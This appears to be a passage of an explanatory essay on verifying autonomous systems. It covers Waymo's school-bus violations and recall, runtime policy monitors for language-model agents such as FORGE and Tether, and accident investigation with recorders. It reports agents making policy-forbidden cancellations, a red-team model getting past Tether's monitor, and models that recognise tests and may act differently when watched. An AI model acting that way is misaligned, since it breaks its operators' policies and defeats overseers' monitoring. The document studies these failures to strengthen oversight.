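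Less severe crashes are more common, so they give firmer results. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. The second figure corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, about 3 instead of 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99% if the human benchmark is right. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, found 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do, but not that they obey traffic law.

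### The stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop and wait for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo that did not wait. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm.

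The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It knew of one incident and no injuries, but because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. They first recorded a Waymo car illegally passing a bus in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still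 in the road. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software has features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a 20 August release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

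Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company rolled out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and the new software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Waymo had written to reassure the Austin district on 5 November. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). In December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction.

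The fault may not explain every violation. Waymo dated the first known case of the fault to 22 September, a month after Austin's cameras recorded their first violation, and linked 12 citations to the fault. Delays in issuing tickets may account for some of the difference, but there may also have been other causes from the start.

Another cause was a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.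 Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it.

By mid-January the district's count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB had added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation.

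In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction, according to a Reuters report, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. The NTSB has yet to publish its final report, which the safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected to take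 one to two years.

### The stopping rule as a theorem

The part of the law that Waymo's cars broke most clearly is the duty to stay stopped. As a formula, it might be

□((signal ∧ stopped) → ○(stopped ∨ ¬signal))

The formula requires that if the car has stopped for a bus whose signal is on, then at the next step the car is still stopped or the signal is off. Because this applies at every step, the car has to wait until the signal is off. This is stricter than Texas law, which also lets a driver go when the bus driver waves them on. A car that never stops satisfies the formula, so a separate formula is needed to require stopping. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some Waymos had not stopped at all.

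If an engineer had tried to prove this formula before August 2025, using a model that contained the rules about school buses and priority vehicles, the model checker would have tried every output of the prediction software, including "this car is blocking the bus". It would have returned a three-step counterexample in which the car stops, that prediction arrives, and the car moves off.

The timing of the fault is a strong argument for proof. By Waymo's account, the features that caused it were already in the software before the August release, but the behaviour appeared only when the predictions changed. Road tests of the earlier software could have gone on for millions of miles without triggering the fault. A model checker can cover a prediction however rarely it occurs on the road. The checks used on care-robot rules could have found the same conflict from the rules alone, since one rule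 requires the car to wait and the other requires it to move.

The engineer would have needed to put both rules in one model, because a proof about the school-bus rule alone would have succeeded but not helped here. She would also have needed the part of the software that weighs the two priorities to be in a form that a model checker can read. If a neural network weighs them, there may be no such part. A separate program could still enforce the formula by vetoing any movement while the signal is on, as the supervisor vetoed Pac-Man's moves.

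No proof about the car's decisions would have prevented the January violation. The car stopped as it should and moved off only after a person told it that the signal was off. The theorem "the car never passes a bus that it believes is signalling" remained true throughout. An engineer could include the remote assistant in the model, but she would have to let the assistant give wrong answers, as the model of the table-leg handover needed a person who might look away. The model checker would then find the violation, and she would have to choose a remedy. For example, the car could ignore the assistant's "No" while its own cameras detect flashing lights, though it might then wait a long time behind a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on.

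RSS would not have helped either. None of the violations in the recall report led to a collision, and a car can pass a school bus while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

### Why the crash figures did not reveal it

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That can be true despite the violations, which added nothing to the total because crash statistics do not count illegal driving that ends without a crash.

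Even if the violations were dangerous, they would barely change the total number of injury crashes. If one violation in a thousand injured a child, the 24 in Austin would be expected to cause 0.024 injuries, while Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes over all its miles. A rare situation can therefore be many times more dangerous than it should be without noticeably changing an average over 270 million miles.

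We can't tell whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers without knowing the number of violations per stopped bus. NHTSA sought this figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which required Waymo to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or roughly 190 per school week. Waymo's 1.5 a week were less than 1% of that total, but its cars could still have passed buses illegally more often per encounter than human drivers did, if they made up an even smaller fraction of the cars that met a stopped bus.

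The district's cameras supplied the evidence because Waymo did not control them and they recorded violations whether or not anyone was hurt. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects that many more violations went unrecorded where buses have no cameras. This is plausible because the whole driverless fleet used the faulty software.

### Testing the correction

Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the correction before its release but does not describe the tests. The obvious test would be to replay the recorded violations in simulation with the new software. If the car remains stopped each time, the correction has removed the known fault in those situations, but this test would not cover violations with a different cause.

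In early December, Waymo also tested two of its cars in Austin for four hours. The district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. The transport director said Waymo had another two or three violations after the tests.

A test of this size could not have ruled out such violations. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars in Austin met 1,000 stopped buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week, the violation rate would be 0.15%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate had fallen below that would take 2,000 encounters without a failure. Each car would have had to meet a bus every 14 seconds to fit that many into four hours. A car park also has no impatient traffic and, unless the testers arrange it, no remote assistant who might give a wrong answer. A car-park test is better suited to checking whether the cars recognise different makes of bus.

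Ordinary service provides a larger test. If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, its cars received none for about 20 school weeks between late March and early November. At the earlier rate, Austin alone would have issued about 30 in that time. With 95% confidence, the new rate is at most about one every seven school weeks, so something improved a great deal. But this estimate relies on Waymo's own statement and counts only citations, which only some places issue.

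NHTSA found that most incidents came after the correction, but the weekly rate could still have dropped. Austin's cameras had been recording Waymo violations for about three months before the correction was complete, and the period afterwards could be several times as long. The finding does show that the correction did not stop the violations, although the Austin district had asked Waymo to guarantee that they would stop.

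Good results in school bus tests are also weak evidence of how a car handles other conflicts between priorities. In June 2026 Waymo filed another recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo said this was partly because the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards. More school bus tests would not have exposed that fault, but an engineer who checked every pair of priorities for conflicts might have found both it and the school bus fault.

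## Language-model agents bound by written policies

An engineer can list what a car might do about a stopped school bus, but not everything an agent built on a language model might do, because the agent works by producing text and calling other programs. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, has tools for looking up and changing bookings, along with a written policy that may run to hundreds of lines of ordinary English. A single mistaken tool call can cancel a real flight. Winikoff could try every start of his cleaning robot on a small grid, but nobody can try every conversation with an airline's agent, because customers can ask for anything in any words.

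### How τ²-bench keeps score

Much of the evidence about such agents comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second language model plays the customer. In the phone company's tasks, *τ²-Bench* (2025) gives tools to the customer as well as the agent. The agent succeeds if the customer's data show that, for example, the mobile connection works again.

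Every task has an answer key, and a run succeeds when the final database and any required messages match it (*Divergent Paths*, 2026). The keys have contained mistakes. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release includes more than 75 corrections to airline and retail tasks, so older scores partly reflect grading errors.

The score depends on how the run ended, so an agent that cancels the right booking without asking for confirmation can still match the answer key, even if the policy requires it to ask first.

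### A polite conversation and a wrong cancellation

An airline serving real customers has no answer key for their requests. The usual substitute is a judge, another language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did well. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether a judge is a fair substitute, using 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and retail tasks. Im scored each conversation against the answer key, with a judge, and with the same judge after giving it the policy. Im also scored each with a short program that compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one.

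In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway. The run fails against the answer key, and the two-fact check reports a forbidden change. The judge passes the run because the conversation ends politely and the customer gets what she wanted.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the answer key on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed against the key. To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. They assessed separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, kept to the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone.

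| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was handled correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Entirely correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Two-fact check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

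The two-fact check could not have missed any of the 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted only runs in which the agent changed the database when the task called for no change. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the people thought the agent's decision about the database was wrong. The answer key caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy 34, and the two-fact check 24. Judges based on GPT-4.1 mini, a much smaller model, caught at most 9. In 25 of the 29 runs that the two-fact check missed, the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

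GPT-5.6 Sol caught 51 of the 53 when it had the policy, but only because it failed nearly everything, including 40 of the 55 runs with no fault. Its result without the policy is also uncertain, since six passes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 79%.

None of the evaluators measured policy compliance well. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched the human labels in 69% of cases, while the answer key, the two-fact check and the GPT-4.1 mini judges matched them in 60% to 67%. The human labels are themselves not very reliable. Im and the colleague, who worked for the same organisation, at first agreed on only 65% of the conversations. After they narrowed the question to whether the final state complied with the policy, they agreed on 74%, which amounts to 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

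The narrower question also leaves out how the agent reached the final state. Im cites Rabinovich and others' study of the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

### What a policy engine guarantees

Engineers can use runtime enforcement instead of grading the agent afterwards. A program outside the agent blocks forbidden actions, as Neufeld's supervisor blocked Pac-Man's moves. The guarantee does not depend on how the language model reasons, so the model can be a black box.

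Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, called FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Its rules are written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links from each event to the later ones it may have influenced, so a rule can refer to an action's history. In one test, a team of agents looked up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval in the current session, so the rule allowed a look-up only if the graph linked it to such an approval. The agents made 40 unapproved look-ups in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They answered the medical question correctly in all 15 trials either way.

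Datalog suits policy enforcement because a finite set of facts always produces one definite answer. If the rules derive both a permission and a denial, the denial takes precedence. In tests on τ²-bench, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that if the rules derive a denial for an action, the action never takes effect. This follows from FORGE's design, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives facts that describe events accurately. Both conditions depend on how engineers install FORGE. In one set of tests, the remaining failures concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not intercept.

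An accurate log can also be misleading. One of the airline rules depends on the customer's stated reason for cancelling. If she gives a false reason, the log correctly records what she said, but the agent may cancel a booking that the airline did not intend to let her cancel.

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor for agents that write software and run commands on a computer, and it comes with theorems about whole sequences of actions. Each command first runs in a disposable layer over the file system. The monitor observes what the command does and translates it into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. It keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows every action.

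The policy labels each file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order of confidentiality. A copy inherits the label of the original. The same command to upload a report may therefore succeed in the morning and be blocked in the afternoon, because the agent has since copied sensitive figures into the report.

For a policy, a starting state S₀ and a description of the bad states, the theorem to prove is

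∀ā ¬bad(exec(S₀, ā))

Here ā is any finite sequence of abstract actions, and exec(S₀, ā) is the state after the monitor has dealt with them all. In one of the bad states, the agent has seen Secret data. Let T be the highest label of anything the agent has seen. Only two kinds of action can raise T, reading something on the computer and receiving data from the network, and each replaces T with the higher of T and the source's label. The policy denies both if the source is Secret. So if T is at most Sensitive before an action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards, and by induction it never reaches Secret.

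Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove seven such properties for a policy of 24 rules. Another of the seven is that an agent can never gain administrator rights after seeing Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data.

The theorems are about abstract actions, so they don't establish that the monitor translates real commands correctly. The researchers could only test the translation. They generated chains of file operations whose correct translation they knew, ran them as real commands and compared the results. They also had a language model try to get past the monitor. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, through gaps in the translation, and in none after three rounds of repairs.

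In two collections of recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. Tether's figures are less impressive than they look, partly because its scope excludes runs that use databases or background processes and runs where the harm lies in the content, such as a bad change to a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs in one collection and 22% in the other need a person or model to read the content. They also refined the policy by running it on traces from these collections until it stopped blocking too much, so the 4.7% partly reflects this fitting.

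Neither system can establish that the policy is the right one. A language model can translate an English policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that isn't in the original. They recommend checking that each English requirement has a formal rule and that each formal rule has a source in the English.

### Duties that no single action breaks

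A check on proposed database changes cannot enforce a duty that involves no such change. For example, when a customer's phone has no signal, the phone company's policy requires the agent to diagnose the fault, give an instruction and verify the result, in that order, and the agent may do all of this without changing the database. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *POLICYGUIDE* that 54% of the requirements in this policy involve a fixed order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

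The agent had a guide that follows a flow chart of the policy. Before each reply, the guide identifies the current stage of the conversation and gives the agent the next step. With the guide, the share of the phone company's tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. With only a check on proposed changes, the share was 20%.

The guide comes with no formal guarantee of compliance, however. A language model decides whether each step is complete, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can ignore the guide's advice. To prove that an agent always obtains consent, engineers would need a formal test for when a customer's words count as consent. Deciding when a care robot's user counts as underdressed is the same problem.

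### Why gates helped in July but not in November

Two studies of the same benchmark reached different conclusions about gates, the checks between an agent and the database. In July 2026, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu) reported that four simple gates raised a small model's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In November, Im found that gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes on airline and retail tasks.

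The gates had little in common:

| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | A short program | A language model, GPT-4.1 mini |
| Evidence | The database itself | At most 20 recent messages, each cut to 800 characters |
| After a rejection | The agent sees the reason and carries on | In the strictest version, the agent gets two chances to correct the action, then the conversation ends |
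| Main measure | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes made |

Only the strictest version of Im's gates could block a change; the weaker versions let it through even if the agent never satisfied the gate. The strictest version sometimes blocked legitimate changes. In one retail conversation, it repeatedly rejected one because it found no evidence that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a 1,304-character result, and the gate received only the first 800. In another, the gate flagged the customer's identity as unproven because that part of the conversation was no longer in the excerpt. Im did not measure how many of the bad outcomes were due to missing text, but 59% of retail results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results.

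Finding no significant reduction also does not establish that there was no reduction. In paired airline runs with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, a forbidden change occurred only without the gates in 11 pairs and only with them in 4. The difference could be chance or a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

A good gate can help an agent complete its tasks because τ²-bench's airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if it violates the policy. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of failures the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error, so the agent had no reason to change course. The retail tools already check many conditions, so a retail gate mostly repeats those checks, and the researchers found no benefit from adding one. Im's figures fit this explanation, since agents without gates made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8%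 of retail runs.

FORGE's results also suggest that design made the difference. It applied its rules to recorded facts and blocked what they forbade. With three stronger models, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one of the models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

The gates were deterministic, but not all of them were correct. The gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain, but removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, so the cause of the gain is less certain than the gain itself. The explanation the agent received after each rejection may have helped as much as the block. They wrote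 the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks. If a gate crashes, it lets the action through, which limits what the gates can guarantee.

### What the log has to contain

Im's gate failed because it never received the fact it needed. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar gap in the records that researchers use to test monitors. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, each requiring an approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or moving money, and applied them to recorded runs from existing benchmarks without running any agent.

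The rules work when the log contains the approval. In one recorded run, an agent searches a database, reads an entry, gets confirmation to delete it and then does so. The monitor raises no alarm because the approval came first. But the records of AgentDojo, a widely used security benchmark, contain no approvals, so a rule against deleting without approval flags every deletion, as a list of forbidden words would. The five rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which an attacker had succeeded in misusing the agent, but also 29.3% of the harmless ones. Because harmless banking tasks also involve moving money, the figures for banking were 97.4% and 79.2%.

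The records also had no timestamps, so it was impossible to check how recently a customer had given consent. The logic could express such rules, and the monitoring software did not cause this problem. On one benchmark, four separate monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 runs.

Before a monitor can apply such rules, someone has to decide which recorded actions count as approvals, payments or deletions. Kekatos and colleagues did this by searching for keywords. At first they treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but it also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. They propose a standard record with twelve fields that would let a monitor enforce rules about an agent's history. For example, an airline that wants to enforce "cancel only after the customer confirms"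 must first record each confirmation as a separate event.

### Agents that recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it would in use. A driverless car in a car park full of school buses does not detect that it is being tested, but a language model may do so and then act differently.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for test awareness by examining a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. An automated judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from the behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that score, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Reading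 what a model writes is not enough to detect test awareness, which Anthropic had described in June as significant and "not always verbalized" in the earlier Mythos 5.

Suppose that an agent passes n tests without a violation, but that its behaviour in 43% of them reveals nothing about ordinary use. Only 0.57n tests then count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to

3/(0.57n) ≈ 5.3/n.

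For 100 tests that is 5.3% instead of 3%. (The 43% comes from audits designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the share in customer-service tests could be quite different.)

This correction is valid only if the agent recognises tests at random. It could instead recognise exactly the scenarios where it would otherwise have broken the rules, perhaps because a tempting opportunity looks staged. The remaining tests would then contain no evidence about such opportunities, and adjusting n could not supply it.

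Test awareness might also make an agent behave worse, if it concludes that no real person will suffer. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour, in either direction. The objection seems fair, because an outsider cannot correct the test results without that estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does acknowledge, as a limitation, that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

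Enforcement avoids part of this problem. FORGE blocks a forbidden cancellation whether or not the agent treats the customer as real. But engineers often decide which rules to write by watching agents in tests, and they learn less from an agent that is cautious during testing.

### Proofs about effects on the world

None of these guarantees extends beyond the agent's tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending proofs to an AI's effects on the world. This approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model. For an AI that helps run an electricity grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to each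 command, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year.

One objection to formal verification is that a proof may be worthless if its world model is wrong, and nobody has a good enough model for most of the harms people worry about. Engineers have equations for a power grid, but not for how a frightened customer will react to advice or how a rumour spreads.

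Supporters reply that the model does not have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possible behaviour and the guarantee can be a limit on a probability. Engineers can also restrict the AI to one well-understood task and switch to a simple backup controller if measurements stop matching the model. These are reasonable answers for a grid, but a cautious model can also raise false alarms, as Tether already does on a small scale. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, and if a search command opens every file on a disk, it treats the agent as having read the secret ones. Of its 74 false alarms, 17 came from reads of this kind. A world model that allowed for everything a customer might do after a phone call would probably prevent the agent from saying anything useful.

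The specification is also hard to write, because "cause no harm" has no agreed mathematical form. A short, plausible list of values can go wrong, as it did with the smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire. Supporters suggest starting with narrow harms that are easy to define, such as a blackout. That would make the method useful for some dangerous machines, but it would leave out most of what an airline's policy covers.

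Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, which was another objection to verification. A language model wrote the Lean proofs for Tether. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Mathematicians at Imperial College London had begun the same task in 2024 with five years of funding. Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step. This also answers De Millo and colleagues' 1979 objection that no one would read thousands of lines of verification, since no one needs to read them.

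People still have to read the statement that was proved, because a proof checker cannot detect a badly chosen goal, like the cleaning robot's. A careful person can read Tether's seven properties in a few minutes, but judging whether the abstract actions match what a computer does takes far longer.

In 2026, the world models in working systems of this kind were still small. Tether's contains files, network addresses and permissions, and FORGE's contains logged events and whatever facts its users supply. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the larger ambition with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple was appointed to direct. An everyday assistant that takes open-ended requests would first need a new policy for each one. Palumbo and colleagues describe it as an open problem to generate such policies with a guarantee that they match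 the user's intent.

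## Accountability after something goes wrong

Engineers usually produce proofs and trials to justify putting an agent into service. If the agent later hurts somebody, people want to know what happened, why, and who should be held accountable. To learn what investigators need, the roboticist Alan Winfield, the computer scientist Marina Jirotka and their colleagues have staged robot accidents with volunteers and had other people investigate the accidents.

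### A staged accident in a warehouse

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe an accident they staged in February 2024. Paul, a fictional warehouse worker, wears a powered suit on his arms to help him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denies it.

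Mike goes home. Paul carries on alone, against his manager's advice and without waiting for a new supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. He later says the suit stopped responding, so he could not raise his hands to protect himself. His manager thinks Paul was upset after the fight and made a wrong movement.

Only the volunteer who played Paul knew the whole story beforehand. Two investigators arrived afterwards, inspected the scene and interviewed six people. They also had data from an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a device or program that securely records sensor readings, motor data and control decisions. The suit's recorder was designed to store 12 values every second: four muscle sensor readings, two activation signals for the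 elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

When Paul fell, all the recorded values dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power, and they were right, because the organisers had planned to disconnect it. Without the recorder, they would have found it harder to reject the manager's theory, although the paramedic had also noticed that the suit was too stiff to move.

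Winfield and colleagues call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of a power loss. Yet they recommend that the recorder store a regular "heartbeat" entry confirming that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has failed. The zeros were therefore more conclusive when combined with what Paul and the paramedic said.

The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which counts in Paul's favour, but a genuine fault that day had kept the muscle readings out of the record. Even a complete record might not have settled it, because a quick shove can fall between readings taken a second apart, and a man can push with his shoulder without bending his elbows.

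### What witnesses and recorders miss

Witnesses can forget what a robot did. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021), 22 volunteers in an online role-play found an elderly neighbour on the floor beside her care robot. When the interviewer asked them immediately afterwards what had happened, several did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even after a prompt. The scene consisted of still pictures and narration, which may be easier to forget than a real robot.

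The team had staged two other investigations before the warehouse one. According to the RoboTIPS website, investigators in 2022 correctly deduced a care robot's part in an accident. In 2023 they worked out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved, in a scenario that included a software virus. In every case they had the recorder's data, and no second group investigated the same accident without it. The exercises therefore show that investigators can use a recorder, but not how much it helps them.

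UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues more strongly for recorders, claiming that without one it is "more or less impossible" to find out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why. That seems too strong about what the robot was doing. Witnesses established that Paul was working unsupervised, and cameras on the buses, not in the cars, recorded most of the violations that preceded Waymo's school-bus recall. The claim is closer to the truth about why, since in Waymo's case the company's own engineers provided the explanation.

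A recorder's data can also mislead investigators. The warehouse investigators thought they would have asked better questions if they had read the data before the interviews, but they warned that logs are persuasive and record only part of what happened. They also found the data hard to interpret, had no exoskeleton expert on the team, and wanted software that could plot the readings or play them back.

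An injured person would find it harder still. *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that UK common law presumes that a computer was working properly when it produced its data. Anyone who disputes this needs an expert, which is expensive, and the best experts may work for the manufacturer being sued. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to be faulty.

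### Who owes an account to whom

Finding the cause of an accident does not determine who should answer for it. Researchers disagree about what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper identifies a common core in which one party has a duty to explain its conduct in some area to another party, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences.

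The process has three phases. The first party gives its account, the two sides debate it, and the second party reaches a judgement. The consequences may include a penalty, compensation, putting right the original failure, or changes to prevent a repetition. Applied to the warehouse, this gives at least three separate relationships:

| Who must explain | To whom | For what | Possible consequence |
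|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | His employer | Working alone against advice | A warning or retraining |
| The employer | Paul | Leaving him free to ignore that advice | Compensation, and a binding rule about stopping work |
| The manufacturer | The employer and Paul | A suit that freezes when it loses power | A redesign |

The investigators recommended both the binding rule and the redesign. The suit itself is not in the table because it cannot defend its conduct and a penalty would mean nothing to it.

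Cranefield and Oren still want software agents to take part in such exchanges. In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because it met an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its norms allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and has the mapping drones fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator had never consulted a technician.

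The robot had complied perfectly with its norms, so a compliance check would have found no violation. The operator's questions revealed that the norm was badly chosen. But the fix was an untested change to the system, and nobody examined it as carefully as the original failure.

Accountability also requires a standard for judging conduct, which need not be perfection. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a city council that builds its drains for a storm expected once in 20 years. If a once-in-a-century storm floods the town, the council can defend itself by showing that it followed best practice. Likewise, a developer whose robot fails at a rate that everyone accepted beforehand may owe the injured person an explanation, and perhaps compensation, without deserving a penalty. That defence depends on whether someone estimated the rate properly.

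### Transparency in testable levels

Transparency is the degree to which others can find out what an agent did and why. It helps people hold someone accountable, but it does not give them the power to do so. A company could publish every log from its robots and still refuse to answer questions about them. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes between access to information, the capacity to demand answers, and the capacity to impose sanctions or compensation. He finds only a soft form of accountability when people lack the last of these.

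IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, makes transparency testable. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, the draft defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor marks each level's requirement as met or not met.

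For users, the levels are roughly these:

1. The user receives information about how the system works and what it will do in typical situations.
2. The user can also practise with interactive training material.
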